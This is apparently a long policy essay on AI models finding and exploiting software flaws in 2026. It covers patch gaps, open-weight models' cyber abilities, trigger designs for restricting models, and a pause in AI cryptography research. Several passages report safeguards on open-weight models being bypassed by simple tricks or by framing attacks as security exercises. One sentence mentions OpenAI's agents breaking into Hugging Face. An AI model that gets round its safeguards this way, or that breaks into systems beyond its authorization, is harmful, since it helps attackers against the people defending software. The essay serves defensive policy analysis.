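Allied countries can lose access too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

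The worldwide shutdown was temporary. By August 21, Anthropic was describing Claude Fable 5, one of its newest models, as broadly available and was running scans on Mythos 5 for business customers. It is less clear whether the government had withdrawn the June order, narrowed it or granted licences. The difference matters to foreign hospitals and power companies because the government can refuse or revoke a licence without making a new rule.

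Other controls remained. Anthropic's ban on Chinese and Russian companies applied throughout the year, and since October the US government has helped review every application for Specialized Access. A foreign team that tests its own country's power grid can therefore use the least restricted version of the model only if an American company approves it after a review involving the US government.

How much this matters depends on how much defenders need the newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski think the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still exploit basic failures such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbors, and keep open-weight models as a fallback, because a foreign government can't switch off a model already running on a country's own computers.

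That fallback is useful but weaker than the leading models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench and did not reach full control on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. ExploitBench tests exploitation, and the gap may be smaller for ordinary bug finding. Anthropic says that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. A country that lost access to the leading models could continue much of its routine defensive work, but it would be more likely to miss the most sophisticated flaws.

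## Are flaws fixed before attackers find and use them?

A country that loses access to the leading models can still use open-weight ones, but so can criminals. Early access to a better model therefore helps defenders most if they fix the flaws they find before open-weight models catch up. In open-source software, AI has so far found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. By the end of August 2026, less than five months after Project Glasswing began, anyone could download a model able to build some complete attacks by itself.

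### The patch gap

Suppose an AI model finds the photo viewer's missing length check. Two days later, the volunteer adds the one-line patch to the viewer's public code, but doesn't release a new version for another ten days. During those ten days, attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix while every user still runs the old version. Many users then take another month to install the new one. Security researchers call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap.

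*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how well an attacker could use this gap with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For each of six Firefox versions released in September and October, the model received only information that was public at the time, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

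Those figures leave out the cost of preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including building a realistic test environment. A beginner couldn't simply pay $1,000 for an attack, but a criminal group that had built the setup once could reuse it for each new version. The published fixes also weren't enough to attack the most recent versions, because those attacks needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, which should make such attacks harder.

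A similar effort against Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

Keeping source code secret gives only limited protection, because a model can compare the compiled program before and after a patch. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview studied 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source isn't public, and produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary account full control. It also produced eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

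Real attackers can be just as quick. Arghire (2026) reports in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that in September attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, one day after it was disclosed. A volunteer who updates a server only on weekends could have been attacked before the next update. Arghire doesn't mention any use of AI.

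Sometimes an update doesn't remove the flaw. The Alpine Linux project upgraded its GitLab server but later found that a flaw in Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses, was still there. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the project rebuilt the server after someone tried to exploit the flaw. Other systems are hard to update. The blog post *a year to fix security* (jyn.dev) argues that installing patches is harder than writing them, because critical systems may need a technician on site or a slow, staged update to avoid an outage.

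Developers can shorten the gap by keeping a fix private until they are ready to ship it, as Ament and colleagues recommend, but details can still leak. In October, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, got out before the fixes were ready, and PHP's developers had to schedule emergency releases (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Firefox and Chrome have also started shipping updates every week, which is much faster than most software but still slower than GLM-5.3's two days or less.

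### How often do both sides find the same flaw?

Fixing a flaw only hinders attackers who already knew about it or would have found it later. Researchers call it rediscovery when two parties find the same flaw independently. The benefit to defenders depends heavily on how often rediscovery happens.

Suppose the photo viewer has grown into a large program with 1,000 flaws. Attackers know about 20 of them, and defenders use AI to find and fix 200. If neither side's search favors particular flaws, the defenders will fix about a fifth of the attackers' 20, because they have fixed a fifth of all the flaws in the program. In general:

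flaws attackers keep = flaws they know × (1 − share that defenders also fix)

| Flaws in the program | Share of the attackers' flaws that defenders fix | Flaws attackers keep, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20%, by chance | 16 |
| 1,000 | 60%, because both sides use similar tools | 8 |
| 250 | 80%, by chance | 4 |

The defenders fix 200 flaws in every row, but the benefit varies a lot. It is also smaller than the last column suggests, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If an attacker knows three flaws and the defenders have a 60% chance of fixing each, the defenders will fix all three about 22% of the time (0.6³), leaving the attacker at least one unfixed flaw the other 78%. Even with a 90% chance of fixing each, the attacker would still have at least one 27% of the time.

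The fixes also make the attackers' next search harder, by an amount that depends on the share of flaws that remain. A random search that once found ten new flaws would find eight if 800 of 1,000 were left, but only two if 50 of 250 were left.

Users who update slowly can end up worse off for a while. In the first row, attackers have 16 secret flaws that work on every computer. On computers without the updates, they can also try the 200 flaws defenders have just published, for a total of 216 possible ways in instead of 20.

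In 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* whether looking for flaws was worth the effort. If software has very many flaws and attackers rarely find the same ones as defenders, disclosure mostly informs attackers. His data didn't clearly show that finding flaws was depleting the supply.

RAND, an American research institute, later studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. Its 2017 report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year, or about one of the 20 flaws in the example. It also estimated that an exploit remained usable for almost seven years on average. Another 2017 study, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public bug reports and put yearly rediscovery at 15 to 20%. That rate may be higher because bug hunters look for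 the same easy flaws, whereas the owners of a secret stockpile keep the ones that others are likely to miss.

AI may have raised these rates, although nobody seems to have measured how often attackers and AI-equipped defenders now find the same flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 helped identify during a safety evaluation. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers win prizes for demonstrating new exploits. According to OpenAI, the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. If all five relied on that flaw, most of the Firefox entries used the same flaw that GPT-5.5 had helped find. But OpenAI is the source for why the teams withdrew, and contestants look for a narrow kind of flaw that lets them take over a browser.

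Other evidence of overlap is weaker because it compares defenders with one another, and criminals may search in different places. Of XBOW's HackerOne reports that were either accepted or marked as duplicates, about a third were duplicates. Google's AI bug finder and its fuzzer shared between 25% and 60% of the flaws they found in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

If rediscovery has become common, each fix is more valuable and leaving a known flaw unfixed is more dangerous. An attacker with a similar model would probably find many of the known flaws that are still unpatched.

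### More reports than maintainers can handle

In early November, Anthropic knew of 629 patches, which covered only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. If all those patches came after Glasswing's launch in April, maintainers were fixing about 90 flaws a month. At that pace, the rest would take four years, even if nobody reported another flaw. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may not know about every patch. Still, the backlog is much too large to clear in the few months before open-weight models catch up.

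The Linux kernel project has far more resources, and its developers now fix many more flaws per release. TechSpot (2026) reports that each release from version 6.9 to 6.19 fixed about 500 flaws with CVE numbers. The count rose to about 1,000 starting with version 7.0, passed 1,500 in version 7.2, and could exceed 2,000 in version 7.3. AI tools found most of the flaws fixed in recent releases. The increase is partly good news because developers have fixed these flaws, and most were minor or in obsolete code. Maintainers also removed dozens of flaws at once by deleting old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an outdated telephone technology.

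But the people who handle private security reports are struggling. Two years ago they got two or three reports a week, and now they get five to ten a day. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable."

False reports make the problem much worse for small projects. Suppose the photo viewer's volunteer has five hours a week and gets ten reports, four of them real. If each takes half an hour to check, the volunteer spends all five hours checking and fixes nothing. If someone else removed the six false reports first, checking would take two hours and leave three hours for writing patches.

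OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, which began in June, tries to provide that kind of help. Engineers from Trail of Bits, the runner-up in the AI Cyber Challenge, work with maintainers of projects such as curl, Python and the Go programming language. They use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, but a person reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it. The engineers reproduce the flaw, remove duplicates, reassess severity and write a patch in the form the project prefers. OpenAI says its models still produce many false positives, so human review is essential.

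When OpenAI announced the program, the engineers had worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of issues, and had dozens of patches accepted. These counts were early, and many findings were still going through private disclosure, but even full-time specialists with a security-focused model had far more findings than finished patches. The engineers also leave behind tests and tools, which should remain useful after the backlog is cleared. With GPT-5.5-Cyber, they built a large fuzzing setup in less than a day, which they estimate would normally take several weeks.

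### What open-weight and free models can find

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its GLM models had helped find in 269 open-source projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of the 2,436 as critical or high severity.

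Axios attributes the findings to the whole family of GLM models, so TechSpot goes too far in crediting them to GLM-5.3. TechSpot also calls more than 1,000 of the flaws critical, though the ledger groups critical flaws with high ones. Z.ai also had a lot of help. Four days after the ledger opened, noze's *GLM-5.3* found that one security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the entries. Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the flaws, or about 2%, so outsiders couldn't check the rest.

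GLM-5.3 is nearly level with the leading closed models at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, at least in Z.ai's own tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives scores for it and for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5:

| Test | What it mainly measures | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a described flaw | 84.5% | 83.8% |
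| ExploitBench | Progress toward full control | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Number of working exploits | 130 | 247 |

CyberGym doesn't test whether a model can search a large program without hints, but the pattern in its results matches what happened with browsers. GLM-5.3 was skilled enough to exploit Firefox with the help of published fixes, but not Chrome.

Open-weight models can also be cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with Claude Opus 4.6 on security tasks that both could reliably solve. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 $15.17. The institute estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*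 reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.3 by combining several tests into an index. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured a gap of only 93 days for a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this was in general ability, not cyber ability.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate security tasks | 4 months |
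| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of security tests | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

For simpler flaws, there may be no gap. In November, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, described in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he found one in six hours with two free AI models. One of them, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested looking at file-management plugins for WordPress, a website publishing system. He chose WPIDE, which more than 40,000 sites use, and followed the model's instructions about which parts of the code to search for.

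The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. A security company confirmed it within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number. Otto doubts it will lead to a major incident. He expected Linux to be too hard, so he chose a target that few experts had examined. We can't tell from one success how many beginners try and fail, but it shows that someone with little skill can find a real flaw in widely used software without a restricted model.

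### Are attackers using AI to find flaws?

Some flaws are fixed before attackers find and use them. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. A group of criminals planned to use it against many targets at once.

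Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw. Their program contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score, which are typical of AI-written code. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered the attack.

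The criminals attacked a tool that wasn't hardened. Its developer had written an exception into the code that wrongly trusted certain requests. Fuzzers tend to miss such logic flaws, but a model can detect that the exception contradicts the rest of the code. The attackers still needed valid passwords. Google didn't identify the model the attackers used, but it was probably one that anyone could buy or download, since Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

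Government-backed groups are also using AI. APT45, a North Korean group, sent models thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known flaws and check proof-of-concept exploits. A group linked to China posed as a security expert and asked Google's Gemini for help finding flaws in router software. Others get anonymous access to paid models through resellers and automated sign-ups, so some attackers can use models that aren't available for download.

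Open-weight models spare attackers that effort. By June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But Ament and colleagues also had no trouble when they described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise, and none of the model's hosts blocked them.

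It is much less clear that AI has increased the number of successful attacks on unknown flaws. Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) that there was no visible rise in the use of zero-days. He thinks most criminals don't need them, because so many computers still have flaws that are years old. Mosk also found no measurable change in the number of exploited flaws at the firms with early access to Mythos Preview.

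A burst of critical disclosures followed, including the PHP flaws and another GitLab flaw, along with more reported hacks. Some people called it "Black October." The disclosures could mean that defenders, attackers, or both were finding more flaws. They came less than two months after GLM-5.3's release, so a connection is plausible but not established.

### Did restricting the best models buy useful time?

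Fasano and colleagues argue that Glasswing gave defenders a head start, because its members found more than 10,000 serious flaws before a comparable model was available to everyone. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is more skeptical. He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of harm. After Black October he largely stood by this view, but he was nervous and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive, difficult repairs. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack, since a criminal with the Firefox exploit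 would still have to get people to visit the page.

Lambert's comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened in April. When GLM-5.3 came out, some of the world's largest software companies had already been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for almost five months. If the following month was calm, their work may have been part of the reason.

Restriction has also hurt defenders in at least one emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. As open-weight models improve, more defenders will have that alternative, but so will more attackers, and restricting closed models will stop fewer attackers. Z.ai has started offering open-source maintainers free scans of their code with a GLM model.

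The case for restriction is strongest for attacks on hardened targets. Open-weight models are still clearly behind at these attacks, and companies such as Google can use a few extra months well because they find flaws, fix them and ship the fixes themselves. The case is much weaker for ordinary bug finding. Free models can already find simple flaws, GLM-5.3 is close to the best closed models on CyberGym, and criminals had an AI-assisted zero-day by May. A few more months also would not help the volunteer who maintains the photo viewer much, unless someone helped check the reports and write the patches.

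## Could a differently worded trigger spare defensive work?

Governments have already tried to control hacking tools without hindering defenders, through an export-control agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement. Their first attempt covered a lot of ordinary security research, and they took four years to agree on exemptions. The exemptions depend on who receives information about a flaw and why, which an AI developer would find harder to know than an exporter would.

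### An export rule that covered too much

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on a list of weapons and dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) that should need an export license. It had 41 members in 2017, and each applies the list through its own laws. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces its controls on hacking tools to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the list.

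The definition covers software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and that also extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. An exploit that got past the photo viewer's protections and made it follow outside instructions would fit. But the members controlled the technical knowledge for developing intrusion software and the products for creating, delivering or operating it, such as the kits that companies sell to intelligence agencies. They didn't control the software itself.

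According to an early analysis at Just Security, the wording didn't clearly separate spyware from vulnerability information or even automatic updaters. The US Commerce Department's 2015 draft rule would have made this worse by requiring licenses for commercial penetration testing products, and potentially for any exploit a researcher sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies objected that the definition also fit protective software, which hooks into a system and changes how programs run. The control on technical knowledge could also have covered proofs of concept.

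The department withdrew the draft. American negotiators tried to change the international text in 2016 and failed, then succeeded in December 2017. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist already known for her work on vulnerability disclosure, advised them. A member of the negotiating group explained in an op-ed in The Hill that the group wanted to avoid disrupting internet defenses.

The new text exempts technical knowledge that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a break-in. In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), Virus Bulletin welcomed this because the old wording could also have hindered researchers who exchange the tools criminals use to run networks of infected computers.

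Someone who finds the missing length check can now send a foreign maintainer a description of the flaw, an exploit and an explanation of how the exploit works, all without a license. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), from the Commerce Department bureau that administers the American rule, confirms this and adds that the rule doesn't control exploits or information about discovering a vulnerability, so the bureau wouldn't ask a company for the details of a zero-day in return for a license.

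The disclosure exemption applies only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix. The viewer's maintainer qualifies, but a friend who studies similar bugs doesn't, so the finder might need a license to send that friend notes on how to write the exploit, unless the finder intends to publish the research. For government recipients in some countries, even disclosure requires a license. In one of the bureau's examples, an American can train a foreign partner's security staff without a license, but needs one if that country's officials join the class. Hinck also pointed out that the broad definition still seemed to cover legitimate tools used for neither disclosure nor incident response.

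An exporter at least knows who is getting the file. When someone asks a model to search the photo viewer's code, nobody has found a flaw yet, and the AI developer can't tell whether the answer will go to the maintainer or a criminal. The closest the developer can come to knowing is to vet the user. The American rule also withholds its main license exception if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's authorization. As with XBOW, that condition concerns the user's conduct, which a test of the model can't measure.

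### Discovery, with or without an exploit

The simplest AI trigger would be the discovery of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, whether or not the model could exploit them. The startup Magic had a threshold of roughly this kind, and Anthropic uses filters to block some advanced searches for flaws on similar grounds.

A trigger based on vulnerability discovery alone would give the earliest warning, and it would cover help to attackers who have their own exploit writers. But ordinary commercial models were already finding zero-days by spring 2025, so they would meet it. A company could raise the bar to, say, a hundred serious flaws in a month, but it would then restrict the models that maintainers most want.

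Amazon's threshold requires both discovery and exploitation, as does one way of reaching OpenAI's High level. Most bug finding and patching doesn't meet this requirement, because a volunteer can find, confirm and fix a flaw without exploiting it.

Because the condition requires both discovery and exploitation, it wouldn't cover a model that couldn't find new vulnerabilities but could turn every published patch into a working exploit within a day. Attackers would find such a model extremely useful because so many computers run old software. A company could close this gap by making exploitation alone the trigger, and maintainers who only look for bugs would lose nothing.

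Either version would still be a problem for penetration testers, who often have to exploit a website's flaw to prove that it exists.

### Exploits against hardened targets only

OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's second cyber outcome count only attacks on well-protected software, as does part of Microsoft's Critical level. Few people can carry out such attacks, so restricting these attacks affects few defenders. Most work on small open-source projects would stay well below these thresholds.

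The drawback is that the trigger doesn't cover easier targets, such as a water company's outdated computers or the tool in the AI-assisted zero-day case that Google reported in May 2026.

Assessors also disagree about which targets are hardened, as OpenAI's and Irregular's different results for GPT-6 Astra showed. A company could avoid much of this disagreement by naming its targets in advance, for example the current release of Chrome on an updated Windows computer with the sandbox on. It would have to revise the list often, but outsiders could then tell what counted as crossing the threshold, which they can't do with a phrase like "security best practices."

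### An advantage over existing tools

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring how much a model adds to the risk from tools an attacker already has. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and the attacker's skills, money and equipment to a ladder with missing rungs. The same bug-finding model might supply the last rung to an agency that has exploit writers but is short of new flaws, yet leave a lone criminal far below the gate because he still can't write an exploit.

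CSIS would have testers specify the attacker, which obstacle the model removes, which obstacles remain, and whether the ability could also strengthen defense.

Amazon's and Meta's thresholds already contain comparisons. Amazon counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools," which is close to what CSIS proposes. Meta compares against how fast defenders can find and patch flaws.

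The case for this approach is that blocking a search achieves little if anyone can run it with a free model. Its main weakness is that it would most restrict the searches defenders can't do with other tools, as Anthropic's filters already do.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing each new model with a reference model, but the result depends on which one a company chooses. Suppose a company acts only when a new model finds at least 50% more flaws than the best model already available, and each release finds 20% more than the last. No release crosses the threshold, but the fourth finds about twice as many flaws as the starting model (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

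Keeping the same reference model for several years would catch that gradual growth, but it would eventually catch every new model, including ones no better than the free alternatives. A company would have to update the reference on a published schedule and explain each change. Otherwise, it could raise the baseline whenever a threshold became inconvenient.

### Notice and early access instead of refusals

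A discovery trigger doesn't have to restrict users. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting system for AI abilities, loosely based on how researchers report vulnerabilities. A developer or outside researcher who finds that a model has a dangerous ability would tell a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond, before the public heard about them.

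Suppose a developer learns during testing that its new model can find flaws like the photo viewer's in hundreds of programs. The coordinator could alert the agencies responsible for hospitals and power companies, and the developer could give some of those organizations early access to the model so they can search their own code with it. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to look for abilities that would help defenders as well as attackers. CSIS points to GOLD EAGLE, a new American clearinghouse for finding and fixing flaws with AI, as one template for the coordinator.

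A false alarm does little harm when the trigger leads to more tests and a report rather than refusals. It mostly takes up the time of the staff who write and read the report, whereas a false alarm that leads to refusals can block thousands of honest users. A company can therefore set a trigger for tests and reporting low enough to give a useful warning.

Too many reports could still overwhelm the coordinator, much as AI-found bugs have overwhelmed maintainers. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Companies might report everything to avoid liability, or report too little if they weren't sure the law protected them.

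The bigger limitation is that notice doesn't stop a criminal from using the model after its release. It gives defenders time, which helps only if they can use it to fix bugs. Someone also has to choose who gets early access, and small projects could again be left waiting for a list of bugs from someone else's model.

### The triggers applied to real systems

The table applies each trigger to five systems described earlier. For the first four triggers, the assumed response is that the company restricts what the model will do. Big Sleep and XBOW appear as they were in 2024 and 2025, and the contest system is a typical finalist from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

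| Trigger | Big Sleep | Contest system | XBOW | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Defensive use that would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery alone | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Nearly all bug finding, and most automated repair |
| Discovery plus a working exploit | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Probably not caught | Caught | Website testing, and deciding which flaws to fix first |
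| Exploits against hardened targets | Not caught | Not caught | Probably not caught | Not caught | Caught, by OpenAI's assessment | Serious testing of browsers and operating systems |
| Advantage over existing tools | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not caught | Probably caught | Probably caught | Searches that existing tools can't do |
| Discovery, leading only to tests, notice and early access | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | None directly, though a release might come later |

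Some of these judgments are debatable. Opus 4.6 exploited a weakened copy of Firefox twice, so a company that counted any success would have flagged the model. XBOW's early work was mostly on ordinary websites, although its agents later helped attack Chrome.

The fourth row is the least certain because its answers depend on the baseline. A specialized fuzzer might have matched Big Sleep in 2024, and an ordinary one could have found more than half of the contest's planted flaws. Opus 4.6 is a stronger candidate, since it found flaws in Firefox, which other tools had already tested heavily.

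Big Sleep, XBOW and most of the contest systems also ran on general-purpose models. Restricting the model behind XBOW would affect everyone else who used that model for security work, including people who never attacked a website.

The trigger's wording matters most for a model like Opus 4.6. A trigger based on discovery alone would have restricted the model while it was helping Mozilla, but either of the exploit-based triggers would probably have left it available.

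Changing the wording would make much less difference for Astra, which would probably meet every trigger in the table. The effect on defense then depends on which of its abilities the company restricts. OpenAI restricted both exploit writing, the main reason for Astra's rating, and large-scale searches for flaws. A company that wanted to spare defense could restrict only the ability that set off the trigger, at the risk that some attackers would write their exploits with another model.

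A trigger based on discovery alone catches the same systems as the notice-only trigger, and only the response differs. That suggests using two triggers together. A low one, based on discovery, would lead to testing, notice and early access, and a higher one, based on exploitation, would lead to restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies already use tiers to act well before a risk becomes intolerable. A two-step system would still restrict penetration testers and people who study exploits, so it would need a good vetting program for them.

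### Flaws with no quick patch

All of this assumes that defenders can fix what they find. The photo viewer needs one extra line of code, but a flaw built into a chip may last as long as the chip, and a router whose manufacturer has closed may never get an update. A weakness in the mathematics of a widely used encryption method is even harder to fix, because everyone who uses the method has to replace it. Even after they do, an attacker might be able to read encrypted messages recorded before the change.

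Secrecy is less reliable for such flaws because it has to last much longer. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else will find the flaw independently. The chance that nobody does so within *n* months is 0.95ⁿ:

| Time needed for the fix | Chance that nobody else finds the flaw first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% |
| 2 years | 29% |
| 5 years | 5% |

The 5% figure is invented, but at any steady rate, a secret that would probably last through an ordinary 90-day disclosure period may not last through a replacement that takes years.

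The case for restricting discovery is strongest for flaws in encryption methods. A volunteer who learns that a method is weak can't repair the mathematics, while a capable attacker may be able to use the information at once. But replacing the method takes so long that the people who can do it need to hear about the weakness as early as possible. A trigger that required a working attack would waste some of that time. Telling them early and keeping the technical details private seems better suited to these flaws than open publication or a ban on looking for them.

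### The pause in cryptography research

That problem arose in practice in 2026. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The private discussions began in the summer. The government asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

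The request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, and became public in early December. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all three companies paused, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, says they did. According to those sources, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's stopped in November.

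On December 2 the NSA and American technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Google and Mozilla sped up their move to newer encryption.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies described these as weaknesses in the mathematics itself that posed no immediate threat to the public. The official American "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and aren't affected. The companies had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods.

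The companies announced no pause in the statement. They defended their testing, saying that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act." They also moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. So even two companies with advance knowledge and a lot of money expected the work to take months.

The companies were also strengthening safeguards so that their models wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could also limit defensive work. The companies note that people come to trust cryptographic systems because repeated attempts to break them fail, and outside researchers who make such attempts will now get less help from the best models.

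Anthropic and OpenAI cited the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The day before their statement, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) had argued for caution about disclosing discoveries but against slowing the discoveries themselves. Goldwasser welcomed coordination with security agencies and thought people might need time to assess a finding before its release. But she doubted that anyone could keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, so she thought slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

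Her distinction, which coordinated vulnerability disclosure also relies on, fits this case fairly well. Restricting access to the findings addresses the danger of publication without stopping the search, but it doesn't fully address the risk of theft. If a foreign agency steals an attack that a laboratory has discovered, the agency gets it sooner than it would have through its own research. A pause reduces that risk, but only until someone else makes the same discovery.

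One source in Geo News said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to cryptography and Chinese laboratories kept working, the pause would already have used up about two thirds of the American lead. The independent security expert Christopher Soghoian expected the policy to fail for this reason, saying there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with the government and called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue."

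The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules. These could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency see significant findings first. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own classified work. The US government last imposed comparably strict limits on cryptography in the 1990s, and it failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

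A first look would go well beyond the export rules, under which the Commerce Department said it wouldn't ask companies for the details of their zero-days. It would also give the findings to the NSA, which has mixed motives because it helps protect American systems but can use the same weaknesses to read other countries' messages. In this case the NSA did warn the public, sooner than the companies had expected.

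The episode also exposes a risk in the notice-only trigger. The companies reported an ability to the government, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, and the government responded by asking them to stop. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public. A law requiring notice would therefore need to specify what the government may do with a report, how long it may delay a release or a line of research, and who can appeal.
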